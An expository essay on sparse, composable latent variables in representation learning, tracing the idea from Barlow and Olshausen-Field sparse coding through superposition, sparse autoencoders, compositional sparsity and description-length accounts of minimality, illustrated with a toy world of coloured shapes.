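# Sparse, composable latent variables as the target of representation learning

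## What is a minimal set of sparse, composable latent variables?

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as pixels or words, into a form that makes later tasks easier. One long-standing idea is that the data come from a large set of simple underlying quantities, only a few of which are involved in any one photograph or sentence. For example, a photograph has millions of pixel values, but most of them can be explained by which objects are in view, where they are, and how the light falls on them. On this view, a good representation recovers the smallest set of quantities that can account for the data.

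A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that gives rise to the data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) lists four names for roughly the same thing: "sources" in signal separation, "factors of variation" in representation learning, "features" in neuroscience and "concepts" in psychology.

### A world of coloured shapes

Suppose every picture shows a single object, which has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, so there are 100 kinds of object. We could describe a picture with 20 part variables, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square would then switch on two of them, "red" and "square". We could instead use 100 whole-object variables, one for each combination of colour and shape, and a red square would switch on only one. Both descriptions identify exactly which object the picture shows.

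A set of variables is sparse if few of them are active on any one input. Both descriptions are sparse, but the whole-object variables are sparser, with one active out of 100 compared with two out of 20 for the other description.

A variable is composable if it combines freely with other variables and keeps its meaning in every combination. "Red" does the same job beside "square" as beside "star", so someone who has met red squares and blue stars already has both variables for a red star. With whole-object variables, the red star needs a new entry. (The freedom has limits even here. "Red" never combines with "blue", and if a picture could show two objects, the part variables alone would not tell a red square and a blue star from a blue square and a red star.)

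"Minimal" is ambiguous because the size of a set of variables can mean either the total number of variables or the number needed to describe a single input. Using parts as the variables makes the total smaller, while using whole objects means each input needs fewer. "The smallest set" is therefore not well defined until someone specifies how to weigh one number against the other.

### From nerve impulses to explanatory factors

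The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex recode incoming messages to cut redundancy while losing little information. He used the definition of redundancy from information theory, which is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Under his simplifying assumptions, a relay can cut redundancy only by sending fewer nerve impulses on average, so it should encode common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with more.

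Barlow gave a small example in which such a code produces a new variable. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two leave it. A and B both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. In the economical code, neither output fires when neither input does, and both outputs fire only for the rarest input, B alone. If the code also loses no information, one output must fire exactly when only one of A and B fires, which cannot be determined from either input alone. He also speculated that at the highest level of the brain a very few active units, perhaps only one, might represent everything a person senses at a given moment. In terms of the toy world, he left open whether the brain uses parts or whole objects.

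Forty years later, Barlow withdrew part of this in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001). The two human optic nerves carry just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the brain does not seem to compress its messages there. A compact code would also harm learning, because an animal has to estimate how often things happen, and in such a code no single unit fires for the thing of interest and only for that. In one simple model, counting R different inputs reliably took about R units, although log₂ R units would have been enough to tell them apart. Similarly, seven on-off units could label all hundred coloured shapes without any one unit meaning "red". Barlow still thought statistical structure was important, but now thought a code should make it explicit and easy to use. The target is therefore a small set of variables that each mean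 something, rather than the shortest possible code.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned sparseness into a learning procedure in 1996. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small template images:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here φᵢ is a template and aᵢ is its weight in this image. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", so that a few descriptors out of a large set suffice for any one image. Their procedure minimised the squared error between the image and its reconstruction plus a penalty that grows as activity spreads over many weights. It first solved for the weights of each image, then adjusted the templates slightly to lower this sum further, averaged over many images.

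Olshausen and Field first tested their method on artificial images composed from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. They then trained it on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 templates had become localised, oriented, edge-like patches, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The artificial images are stronger evidence that the method recovers true parts, because those parts were known in advance. The true parts of the landscapes are unknown, and the templates' likeness to the visual cortex suggests that brains may use a similar code but doesn't show that scenes consist of edges. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field studied the case that matters most for neural networks, in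 which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions and the elements overlap.

By the time deep learning took off, the idea had become a set of stated assumptions. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, listed ten general "priors", assumptions about the world that a learning system might profit from. Several of them together make up the idea of sparse, composable latent variables:

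- Different underlying factors generate the data, and what one learns about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others.
- Only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any given observation.
- Different tasks draw on overlapping subsets of the same factors.

They backed this with a counting argument. A method that gives each input a single label, as clustering does, needs on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions of the input space. A sparse code with the same number of parameters can distinguish a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of active units, because each unit appears in many combinations, as each colour appears with ten shapes. The argument shows what such a code could express, but not whether the data have factors of this kind. Bengio and his co-authors offered their list as assumptions.

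### Directions in a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and this vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. This definition leaves open whether features are latent variables of the data.

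The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a representation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. In symbols,

x = Dz

where x is the representation, the columns of the matrix D are the directions, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The set of directions is called a dictionary. If a network represented the toy world by its parts, z would have 20 entries, and for a red square x would be the "red" direction plus the "square" direction. The dictionary size, the total number of directions, would be 20, and the description length, the largest number of directions that any one input needs, would be two.

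*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularised the hypothesis in its current form and split it into decomposability and linearity. Decomposability means that we can describe a representation using features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features, which is close to what "composable" means above. Linearity means that each feature has a direction in activation space. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear; a feature such as "contains a dog" is a very complicated function of the pixels. The paper's main reason for expecting linearity is that it makes features easy for the next layer to use. A layer typically takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but not otherwise.

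The early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on analogy questions like this one but below 30% on a larger and more varied test. Klindt and colleagues give a more recent illustration with images. They fed an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and the sum of the first two representations came close to the third. Further examples showed the same effect well above a calibrated baseline, while sums of the raw pixels did not. The set had only ten examples, so it illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

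Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that all features networks use have linear directions from the weak claim that some do. The strong claim already has counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak claim is close to unfalsifiable, because finding one feature without a linear direction doesn't show that other features lack one. They conclude that such a claim is well defined only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

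Their best example is a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations, distinguished white discs from black ones with 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead trained probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model represented the discs linearly by owner, a feature the researchers had not initially considered.

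Even the formula varies between papers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* defines the representation as an unweighted sum of concept vectors, whereas Elhage and colleagues let each feature take graded values. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

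### More features than dimensions

A ten-dimensional space fits at most ten directions at right angles to one another. If a ten-dimensional representation holds all 20 part variables, some of their directions must overlap, so measuring along the "red" direction also picks up a little of any active variable whose direction overlaps with it. Superposition means storing more features than a representation has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

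The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a high-dimensional space can represent more features than it has dimensions with only small overlaps between them. Sparsity reduces interference further because few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data adopt superposition when the features are sparse enough.

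The smallest case has two features in one dimension, where one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. When only one is active, the sign shows which, and a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) recovers its value. When both are active, they partly cancel and the reading is wrong, but this hardly ever happens when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU decoder misses shrinks towards zero, while every purely linear decoder misses at least half. The paper therefore includes the decoder in its definition: features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each one to a stated accuracy.

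Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons have long made it hard to understand networks by looking at individual neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because, as Shi and colleagues note, perpendicular feature directions that don't line up with the neurons would also produce them.

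### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a representation x is a sparse weighted sum, its sparsity might make it possible to recover D and z from x alone. Many different lists z can reproduce the same x, because z can have many more entries than x, but only a few of those lists might have mostly zeros. Finding the sparsest z exactly is computationally intractable in general, even when D is known, and in a trained network D is unknown as well.

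The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximation that takes little compute. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another network's activations from a few active learned units. Each learned unit is one direction of the learned dictionary together with its activation. The version that Bricken and colleagues used processes an activation vector x in these steps.

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed bias vector b from x, multiplies the result by a weight matrix W, adds a second bias c and applies a ReLU: ẑ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). Each entry of ẑ is the activation of one learned unit, and the ReLU sets many of them to exactly zero.
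2. The decoder adds up the units' directions, weighted by their activations, and puts the bias back: x̂ = Dẑ + b.
3. The loss compares x̂ with x and charges for activity: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ẑᵢ. The last term, known as an L1 penalty, is the sparsity rule, and λ sets its price.

Training adjusts W, D and the biases to lower the loss over a very large number of activation vectors. Each direction in D has length one, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. Apart from the encoder, this is Olshausen and Field's cost function, applied to a neural network's activations instead of photographs. They searched for the weights separately for each image, and the encoder replaces that search with a single pass.

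Bricken and colleagues applied the SAE to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using eight billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 learned units. They had tried stronger algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because it was weaker. A stronger algorithm might find variables in the activations that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE can compute little more than one of the model's own layers could.

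The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with low total activity. It has no term for colours or shapes, so it doesn't guarantee that the directions it favours are meaningful, and this has to be tested by experiment.

### The world's variables and the network's

So far "the variables" has meant both the latent variables that generate an observation and the features a network represents. Klindt and colleagues distinguish the two. In their account, a process g turns latent variables z into an observation, such as a photograph, and a network f turns the observation into a representation x = f(g(z)). If x = Dz holds for that same z, then g and f, each highly nonlinear, combine into a linear map. That would be remarkable, and it does not follow from the linear representation hypothesis, under which x is linear in whatever features the network has.

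*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* traces the split to two research traditions. Researchers in causal representation learning assume that true factors generate the data and study whether those factors can be recovered. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by their internal workings, and they use "feature" for various internal units of a model that they can intervene on. Elhage and colleagues lean toward the second tradition. In their preferred working definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, but they wanted to allow for features that no human yet understands.

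We have good reason to expect the two sets to differ. A network that only has to sort the toy objects by shape can discard colour. A network may also find a different variable more useful than the obvious one. Anyone explaining how an Othello board comes about would mention black and white discs, but the model's linear feature was "mine or yours". Photographs and text may have no definite z at all. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming a true generative process is controversial, and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality; the more widely accepted view is that one can extract features from data without claiming that those features produced the data.

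The gap also affects what counts as success. If an SAE returned a unit that fires on exactly the red objects, that would show that colour can be recovered from the activations. But as Shi and colleagues stress, a network need not use a feature just because it is easy to describe in words. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

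### Four claims

The idea of a minimal set of sparse, composable latent variables therefore combines four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. The variables exist. Data such as images and text arise from many simple variables, few of them active at once, each with the same meaning in every combination. In the toy world this is true by construction. For natural images Olshausen and Field called it a conjecture.
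2. They make useful functions cheap to compute. A system that has "red" and "square" to hand should need less machinery for the questions people care about than one that starts from pixels or from a list of whole objects.
3. Training leads networks to represent them. A cheap solution may exist without the training procedure ever arriving at it, and a network that has to recognise only red stars may never separate red from star.
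4. Sparse feature-finding methods can read them out. A network could hold colour and shape along clean separate directions while an SAE trained on it returned a hundred whole-object units and reconstructed every activation almost perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) already counts the units that SAEs find as underdetermined, on the ground that they are not the only way to decompose a model's activity.

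## Why would such variables make a function cheaper to compute?

A theory about functions, which assumes nothing about data, gives the most general support for the claim that useful functions take little computation given the right variables. It starts from the fact that many complicated functions break into small steps. To multiply eight numbers, for example, one can multiply them in pairs, multiply the four results in pairs, and then multiply the last two. This takes seven multiplications, each of only two numbers.

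### Functions built from small parts

We can draw such a calculation as a graph, with the inputs at the bottom, a node for each step, and an arrow from each value to every step that uses it. The arrows never form a loop. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function compositionally sparse if it has such a graph in which each step takes at most c inputs, where c is a small constant, and the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs to the function. For the product of eight numbers, c is two.

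Here, "sparse" means that few arrows lead into each part. Any number of parts can be active at once, and all seven multiplications matter for every set of eight numbers. With sparse latent variables, only a few are active at once.

Nearly everything a computer can do in practice has this property. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, argued that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Danhofer and colleagues give a short proof.

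1. Lay out the machine's run as a circuit of logic gates. At each step, what a tape cell holds depends only on a few symbols and the machine's internal state, so simple gates can compute each moment from the one before. A run of T steps needs on the order of T log T gates.
2. Replace any gate that has many inputs with a tree of two-input gates. An AND of 12 inputs, for instance, becomes 11 ANDs of two inputs each.
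3. Read the circuit as a graph. It has no loops, each gate has at most two inputs, and the number of gates is polynomial because T is.

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) applies the same argument to functions of real numbers by fixing how many bits encode each input and output. Each level of precision gets its own circuit, so a real-valued function has a family of graphs. The paper also replaces each gate with a small group of neurons that computes it, which turns the circuit into a deep network of polynomial size.

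### A thousand inputs

A second theorem is about what a network gains by following the graph. Suppose we want to approximate a function of n inputs with an error of at most ε. A method that doesn't use the function's structure typically needs about ε^(−n/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness and is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. This exponential growth in n is called the curse of dimensionality.

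Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calculates that approximating a function of 1,000 inputs with a smoothness of 1 to within an error of 0.1 takes about 10^1000 parameters. The number is so large because dividing the range of each input into ten steps creates 10^1000 cells, and a function with no further structure can behave differently in each.

A deep network that mirrors the function's graph needs only about ε^(−c/r) parameters for each part, where c is the number of inputs to that part rather than to the whole function. If each part takes two inputs, a 10 × 10 grid covers it with 100 numbers. Joining 1,000 inputs two at a time takes 999 parts, so the total is about 10^5. Parts with ten inputs would still need 10^10 parameters each, so each part must have very few inputs to keep the network small.

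The figure of 10^5 leaves out constants and assumes that small errors in the parts stay small. Poggio's 2025 paper bounds the final error: if there are L levels and each can magnify a change in its input K times, the final error can be as large as L·K^(L−1) times the error of one part. A tree over 1,000 inputs has ten levels. If K is 1, each part has to be ten times as accurate as the whole, and the figure rises to about 10^7. If K is 2, it rises to between 10^12 and 10^13. Both are still negligible beside 10^1000.

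Until recently, the matching results on training data covered only networks with fewer parameters than training examples, but large modern networks have far more parameters than examples. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) closed part of this gap by measuring a network's complexity by the overall size of its weights instead of their number. In its bounds, which hold for networks of any width, the number of examples needed still grows exponentially, but with the number of inputs to the local parts rather than to the whole function.

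### Which graph?

These theorems fall well short of showing why good representations should consist of simple, reusable variables, although they are often the first explanation people give. The first theorem guarantees that some graph exists but doesn't specify which one. Even the product of eight numbers can be computed by 135,135 different trees, each with seven multiplications. The product x₁x₂ is an intermediate result in only some of them, and nothing about the function makes it more real than x₁x₅. One of the open problems that Danhofer and colleagues list is which decomposition a network would learn.

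The intermediate values also don't have to be latent variables of the data. In the graph that the proof constructs, a typical node holds something like one bit of a tape symbol at step 5,000 of some program, which is a valid intermediate value but not a factor that generates photographs. The theorem also applies both to a program that recognises red stars through "red" and "star" and to one that looks them up in a list of a hundred whole objects, since both run in polynomial time. It therefore can't be a reason to prefer one program's variables over the other's.

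Poggio draws a testable prediction from the theory. If the feed-forward layers of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) compute parts with few inputs, it should be possible to delete most of their weights. The number kept in each row or column of a weight matrix should not grow with the layer's width. He cites reports that some large models still work with up to 99% of their weights removed. But training may not find the sparse network, and Poggio says that training often needs dense networks with many spare parameters. Successful pruning would show that few connections suffice, but not what the remaining units represent.

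### Small graphs that nobody can learn

A function can have a small graph that no practical method could find from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, there are families of polynomial-size circuits, all compositionally sparse, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, whatever form its answers take. As with a cipher, someone who holds the secret key can compute the outputs quickly, but they look random to everyone else, so past examples don't help predict the next one.

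This is a worst case, and many sparse functions are easier. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, describe a class that networks can learn step by step. Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. In a staircase function, shorter products lead up to the longer ones, as in

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

A network can first learn x₁, which correlates with the target by itself, then use it to build x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃. Abbe and colleagues proved that a particular class of networks learns such functions in polynomial time under a form of layer-by-layer training. In their experiments, a standard architecture with ordinary gradient training also learned them.

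The product of eight such inputs on its own can't be learned one input at a time. If the inputs are random, someone who knows seven of them can still only guess the answer. The graph is as small as before, but a partial solution predicts no better than chance, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is making progress. The staircase is learnable because its intermediate values are useful on their own, which is not part of the definition of compositional sparsity.

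Another way around the problem is to give the learner the intermediate values. Danhofer and colleagues point out that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable with a training set for each part, and they conjecture that written-out reasoning steps provide this kind of training data for language models. Poggio goes further and says that practical learnability follows from efficient computability, provided that the data "expose the relevant low-arity dependencies", that is, the relations between the few inputs of each part. He needs this condition because the 1986 result rules out the conclusion for input-output examples alone. He thinks that predicting the next word of a text satisfies the condition. Danhofer and colleagues are more cautious and treat the amount of intermediate supervision a learner needs as an open question.

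Even the right architecture does not always make a function efficiently learnable. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on locality and compositionality, proves that deep convolutional networks, in which each unit sees only a small patch of the layer below, can learn efficiently when the target depends only on small local groups of inputs. But functions generated by such a network are too hard to learn efficiently in high dimensions, even when the learner has exactly the same architecture. The thesis concludes that these networks are poor models of the hierarchy in real data, since real tasks are evidently learnable. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (October 2026) still describes learnability and optimisation as open questions in this line of work. Its method learns the network's wiring in order to need fewer examples.

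### Reading a target off the variables

The second claim looks more plausible if we assume that the network already has the variables. Let z be a list of m latent variables, and let the target be a weighted sum of them in which only s weights are nonzero. A method that ignores this sparsity needs about m examples to learn the m weights, while one that exploits it needs on the order of s log m.

The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose which s variables matter, since finding them is the main difficulty. There are at most m^s ways. If each example rules out a fixed share of the remaining choices, the number of examples needed grows like the logarithm of m^s, which is s log m. With s = 3 and m = 10,000, using natural logarithms, this is 3 × 9.2, or about 28. The true number is some constant multiple of that, but still far below 10,000. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*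 (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem behind this kind of count. The theorem comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from few measurements. Here the sparse list is the list of weights, and each example is one measurement of it.

This count is right only if the variables vary enough across the examples, and sparse latent variables often don't. If each variable is active on one input in a thousand, there is about a 92% chance that none of the three relevant variables is active in any of 28 random examples. A learner can't estimate a variable's weight until it has seen an example where that variable is active. So a rule that uses few variables takes fewer examples to learn, but the number rises if those variables are rarely active.

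Suppose each coloured shape has a price, which is the sum of an amount for its colour and an amount for its shape. With the part variables, a linear rule needs 20 weights, while a table of whole objects needs 100. The part variables also reduce the number of examples needed. The prices of 19 objects, the red ones in all ten shapes and the squares in the other nine colours, are enough to work out the other 81. For example, a blue star costs as much as a blue square plus a red star minus a red square. With whole-object variables, 19 examples determine only 19 prices.

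### Does it matter whether the variables come separately?

Separating the variables does not help a plain linear readout, however, because a linear rule can undo linear mixing. Suppose a network holds u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. Then z₁ is (u + v)/2 and z₂ is (u − v)/2, so anything linear in the original variables is also linear in the mixed ones. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. If two representations differ only by an invertible linear map, the best-fitting linear predictors on top of them make identical predictions. This holds whether or not either representation is disentangled, meaning that each of its entries matches one true variable, up to rescaling and reordering.

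Such variables help when the predictor has to be sparse. In the example above, predicting z₁ takes one weight with the original variables and two with the mixed ones. The difference is much larger with many variables, because a target that depends on five of the original variables generally depends on all of the mixed ones. Lachapelle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Limiting the number of weights always reduces overfitting, but it may exclude the correct rule if the representation is mixed. A disentangled representation avoids this second error because the correct rule stays within the limit.

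They tested this with 100 simulated variables, where neighbouring variables were strongly correlated. The target was a weighted sum of some of the variables, plus noise. They created the mixed version by applying a random rotation to the variables. They fitted two kinds of linear regression to each version: lasso, whose penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and ridge, whose penalty shrinks weights without favouring zeros. They measured success by R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for.

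When only 5% of the variables mattered, lasso on the separate variables reached an R² above 0.5 with 25 examples, while every other combination stayed near zero. It needed 50 examples to reach the best possible score, while lasso on the mixed variables needed 150. The formula s log m gives 5 × 4.6, or about 23, for this case, which is in the right range. Ridge regression did equally well on both sets of variables, as the theory predicts. The advantage of lasso on the separate variables shrank as the share of variables that mattered rose to 80%, and with enough examples all the methods performed similarly.

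So the benefit depends on separate variables, a sparse predictor, a target that uses few variables, and a shortage of data. The experiment also gave the learner the true variables, so it measures how much they help a learner that already has them.

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. When many tasks share one representation and each task depends on only a few of the true variables, the representation must be disentangled if it allows perfect predictions with no more weights per task than the true variables need. The true variables may be statistically dependent, which many earlier results of this kind ruled out. However, the tasks must be varied enough that, for every variable, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others, and the weights must not cluster on a few fixed patterns.

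The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are three variables and three tasks, and each task adds up a different pair of variables. Lachapelle and colleagues show that the variables can be mixed so that every task still has only two nonzero weights, which means sparsity does not distinguish the mixed variables from the true ones. Whether sparsity determines a unique set of variables therefore depends on the range of tasks as well as on the data.

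They turned the theorem into a training method and tested it on 3D Shapes, a set of synthetic pictures that vary in six known factors, such as wall hue and object size. Each task's target was a noisy weighted sum of a random subset of the factors. For some strengths of the sparsity penalty, the learned variables closely matched the true factors, even when the factors were strongly correlated. A method that assumes independent factors did much worse when they were correlated. One weakness is that, without the true factors, no simple score shows which penalty strength has separated them.

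The true factors are unknown in *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system learns to sort photographs into new classes from a handful of examples. Sparse classifiers used only a fraction of the 16,000 available features and were about as accurate as classifiers that could use all of them, unless the sparsity penalty was too strong. Sparsity did not improve accuracy on this benchmark, although it had in the simulation.

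### When the variables share dimensions

So far the readout has used the list z directly. In superposition, the next layer has to read each feature from the compressed vector x = Dz instead. People often conflate the claim that x is a weighted sum of feature directions with the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature from x. Garg and colleagues separate the two and ask how many dimensions d each requires for m features, of which at most k are active at once. In the toy world, k is the description length and m is the dictionary size.

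If the decoder can be any algorithm, d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. If the decoder must be linear, d on the order of k² log m is enough. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound for the linear case that matches this up to a factor of about log k, so no arrangement of directions can do much better. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 features and 20 active at once, the first formula gives about 124 dimensions and the second about 3,700.

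The square comes from interference between overlapping directions. In the worst case, the contributions of all k active features to a probe have the same sign, so each overlap has to be below ε/k to keep their sum below ε. Typical overlaps between random directions in d dimensions shrink only like 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The lower bound shows that extra dimensions are still needed when the probe points in a different direction from the one that stores the feature. They are also needed if the features are simply on or off, or if the probe adds a bias and a ReLU.

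The number of dimensions needed for linear access grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features, so there is still room for exponentially many features. But the constants matter at realistic sizes. With 20 active features and an error of at most one half, the random construction in the proof needs about 59,000 dimensions to hold 10,000 features, more than if each feature had its own dimension. By the same formula, it saves space only above roughly 70,000 features. These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features, while a trained network only has to handle the combinations that occur.

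The bound also affects what "minimal" should mean, because with linear access the number of dimensions needed depends much more on description length than on dictionary size. The toy world can be described using 20 parts with two active, or 100 whole objects with one active. The formula for an unrestricted decoder gives the same value for both descriptions, because 2 × log 10 equals log 100. The formula for a linear decoder gives about 12 for the parts and 4.6 for the whole objects. The sizes are too small to take these values literally as numbers of dimensions, but they show that a shortage of dimensions favors whole objects when a network reads its features linearly.

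### The exclusive-or problem

A second advantage of whole-object variables is that a linear rule on them can compute some targets that no linear rule on the part variables can. One example is picking out objects that are red or square but not both, which is an exclusive-or. Under any linear rule on the part variables, the scores for a red circle and a blue square have the same sum as the scores for a red square and a blue circle, because both pairs contain the same colours and shapes. The correct answers sum to two for the first pair and zero for the second. Thresholding the scores doesn't help, because the first two would both have to be above the threshold and the other two below it, so the sums would differ.

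The same target is easy to compute with whole-object variables. The rule gives a weight of one to the nine red objects that aren't square and the nine squares that aren't red, and zero to everything else. Every possible target on the hundred objects is linear in these variables, but again nothing learned generalizes to objects missing from the training data.

Keeping both kinds of variable does not secure both benefits in kernel models, which in effect learn a linear readout on a fixed representation. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) shows that, for an input with a colour and a shape, the output of such a model is a sum of three terms: one for the colour, one for the shape, and one for the pair if it occurred in training. The pair term lets the model fit an exclusive-or on the objects it has seen. A new pair has no such term, so the model just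 adds up the parts. A purely additive rule that has learned 0 for a blue circle and 1 for both a red circle and a blue square will predict 2 for a red square, but the exclusive-or gives 0.

A network with another layer can do better than a fixed linear readout. One unit that computes ReLU(red + square − 1) is active only for red squares, and red + square minus twice that unit is exactly the exclusive-or. In terms of compositional sparsity, this unit is one more part with two inputs. Part variables therefore still keep the computation small when the target depends on a few particular combinations, since each combination needs one extra unit, although the network has to learn from the training data which combinations matter. If the hundred prices follow no pattern, the colours and shapes account for only 19 of the 100 numbers and units for specific pairs have to supply the other 81, so the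 part variables save nothing over the table.

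## What makes a set of latent variables minimal, and is it unique?

Comparing the sizes of two sets of variables only makes sense if both keep the same information about the input. A single on-off variable for "red" is smaller than either description of the toy world, but it omits the shape and doesn't distinguish blue from green. Once we fix the information to keep, we can measure size by the dictionary size, the description length, or the total number of bits needed to write the description down.

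### How much to keep

Statistics has a precise definition of keeping only the information needed to predict a target. A statistic is anything we can compute from the input. It is sufficient for a target if it predicts the target as well as the whole input does, and minimal sufficient if we can also compute it from every other sufficient statistic. If the target is whether the object is red, a single yes or no is minimal sufficient. The object's colour is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal because it separates blue from green, a distinction we don't need to predict whether the object is red. If the target is the exact kind of object, a sufficient statistic must take a different value for each of the 100 kinds.

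Minimal sufficiency determines which inputs a representation may treat alike, but not which coordinates it uses to describe them. The search for latent variables is a search for those coordinates. The pair "red" and "square", the single label "red square" and a seven-digit binary code number all carry the same information, because anyone who has one can work out the other two. All three are therefore minimal sufficient statistics. The same goes for a pair of continuous variables and their sum and difference.

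### Counting directions and counting bits

The toy world's two codes keep the same information, so we can compare them on the other measures.

| Measure | Parts | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 20 | 100 |
| Description length | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to name the active variables | 7.57 | 6.64 |

The number of bits is log₂ of the number of possible choices. There are 190 ways to pick two variables out of 20, which takes 7.57 bits, and 100 ways to pick one out of 100, which takes 6.64 bits.

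Latents for whole objects do better on two of the three measures, so pressure for sparsity alone can favour them. For example, suppose an SAE has an L1 penalty on total activity, and its "red" and "square" directions have length one and are at right angles. Describing a red square with both units takes a total activity of 2, while a single unit that points halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. Other codes are also possible. Anthropic's essay on distributed representations uses four codes for coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989), ranging from "local" to highly distributed.

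Describing the parts takes more bits only because the count of 190 includes 90 pairs that never occur, such as "red" with "blue". A code that picks one of ten colours and then one of ten shapes needs 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 bits, the same as the whole-object code. Each description determines the other, so their best possible codes are equally long. Code length can distinguish two lossless descriptions only if we restrict the kind of code or include the dictionary's length in the count.

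Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary favours parts when data are scarce. If each direction is a list of 20 eight-bit numbers, the 80 extra directions in the whole-object code add 12,800 bits to its total, however many pictures there are. If that code saves 0.93 bits on every picture, its total becomes shorter than that of the parts code only after about 13,800 pictures.

### Description length in bits for sparse autoencoders

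Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this accounting to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend by transmitting the decoder once and then, for each activation vector, the list of active learned units with their strengths. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping reconstruction error below a chosen tolerance. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the number of bits needed for an SAE's activations to measure how concise an explanation is.

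For a dictionary of m units, of which k are active on average, Ayonrinde and colleagues give the approximate upper bound

bits per input ≲ k(B + log₂ m),

where B is the number of bits for one activation strength and log₂ m is the cost of naming one unit. Making an SAE sparser lowers k, but keeping the same accuracy then usually takes a larger m. The bound leaves out the decoder because its cost does not grow with the number of inputs.

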